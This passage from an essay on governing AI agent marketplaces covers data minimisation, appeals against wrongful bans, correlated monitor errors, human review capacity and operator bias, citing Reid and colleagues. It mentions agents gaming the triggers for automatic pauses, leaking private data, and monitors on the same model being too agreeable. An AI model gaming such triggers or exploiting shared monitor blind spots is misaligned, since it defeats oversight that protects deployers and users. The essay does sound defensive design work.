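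Deployers can also avoid putting sensitive data in messages. An agent can work with placeholders for a customer's name and date of birth, and separate software fills in the real details only for an authorised recipient. The agent can also prove that it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its balance. In a 2025 trial by the payment network Swift, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns of fraud instead of customer data.

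These methods help most with data that has a fixed format. Reid and colleagues warn that even agents told to protect private information often reveal it while trying to be useful, for example by sharing someone else's availability. The other side can also infer secrets from a series of refusals and concessions, which no filter on individual messages will catch.

### Appealing a ban

A deployer can lose its customers over a wrongful ban, so before excluding one, the operator should tell it which rule its agent allegedly broke and which records support the charge. The deployer needs enough of the surrounding conversation to show, for example, that its agent was only quoting a malicious instruction. It should also be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision.

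Reid and colleagues recommend that the agreement name arbitrators and standards of evidence in advance, because otherwise each company may insist that its own agent behaved correctly. They also want the triggers for automatic pauses on shared resources to stay secret, so that agents can't game them. Secrecy is reasonable for a brief pause, but a deployer can't defend itself against exclusion if it doesn't know the rule. The operator could publish what it forbids and show the exact detection thresholds only to an arbitrator.

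If the deployer wins, the operator has to restore the deployer's permissions, reputation and deposit, and correct any ban it has passed on to other operators. Having to compensate the deployer for lost business would give the operator a reason to check its evidence carefully before imposing a sanction.

Appeals can make the institution a better deterrent. In the running example, the institution could deter violations that gain an agent up to 18 if it made no wrongful exclusions, but these mistakes lower the limit to about 14. If appeals overturn 80% of wrongful exclusions before they take effect, the limit rises to about 17. If appeals also free one in ten guilty agents, the limit is about 15.4, so the institution can again deter a violation that gains an agent 15.

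This works only if appeals are fast, because innocent agents that the operator has suspended lose business while they wait. It seems best to keep serious suspects suspended, set a short deadline for deciding appeals, and compensate agents that win.

### When the monitor makes the same mistakes

A monitoring program that runs on the same model as the agents may accept the same false claims they do. Reid and colleagues warn that it may also be too agreeable towards the agents it evaluates.

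The usual remedy is to add a monitor that runs on another company's model. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of violations. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1% of violations, but two copies of the same model may both miss nearly 10%. Models from different companies probably fall in between, since the companies train them on much of the same text.

To choose a suitable monitor, the operator has to know which models the agents use. A deployer can't usually tell what model another company's agent runs on, so the agreement should require deployers to tell the operator which models their own agents use. The operator can then test each monitor on the same planted violations and count how often the monitors miss the same ones.

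Human review is another safeguard, but people can't check everything. In the earlier example, a monitor flagged 244 of 10,000 messages. If a person needs ten minutes per flag, reviewing all of them takes about 41 hours. If a second program first narrows the flags to about 50, the review takes a little over eight hours. Human review is feasible for decisions about exclusion, but not for every message an agent wants to send.

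Tired reviewers may approve whatever is in front of them, so Reid and colleagues suggest a maximum workload. If cases arrive faster than people can review them, the operator has to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The operator can also test reviewers by adding known violations to their queue and comparing how many they catch under normal pressure and when they have plenty of time.

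Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, object to the tendency to control algorithms with more algorithms. They fear that each additional layer leaves less room for human judgement, and they want people to keep leading audits. But they accept that manual checks can't keep up with agents. An operator can address both concerns by letting programs hold messages and impose short suspensions, while people write the norms, decide on exclusions and lead the audits.

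### Stopping an operator from excluding its rivals

An operator that sells its own agents' services can gain customers by excluding a competitor. It could do so without inventing a violation, by monitoring the competitor more closely than others or by enforcing a rule against the competitor that it usually ignores.

Separating roles makes it harder for the operator to misuse its position. Companies prevent fraud by not letting the same person request and approve a large payment. Similarly, the people who run the operator's own agents should have no access to competitors' messages, and the people who bring a case should not decide it. The operator may still influence the panel that decides cases if it appoints and pays the members, so deployers should have a say in choosing them.

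An outside auditor can look for bias that no single case reveals. It should examine violations that went unpunished as well as those that led to a ban. Suppose the operator excluded 8 of 10 competitors that broke a rule, but only 2 of 10 other deployers that broke it. The competitors' violations may have been more serious, so the auditor could have reviewers judge the 20 cases again without the companies' names. If the difference disappears, the operator has to explain its original decisions. The auditor should also check how closely the operator monitored each group, because the operator is likely to miss more violations in a group it monitors less.

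The auditor depends on the operator for evidence, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI. It therefore needs a contractual right to choose its own sample, compare that sample with records that deployers hold, and publish its conclusions. The operator shouldn't be able to dismiss the auditor for an unfavourable report.
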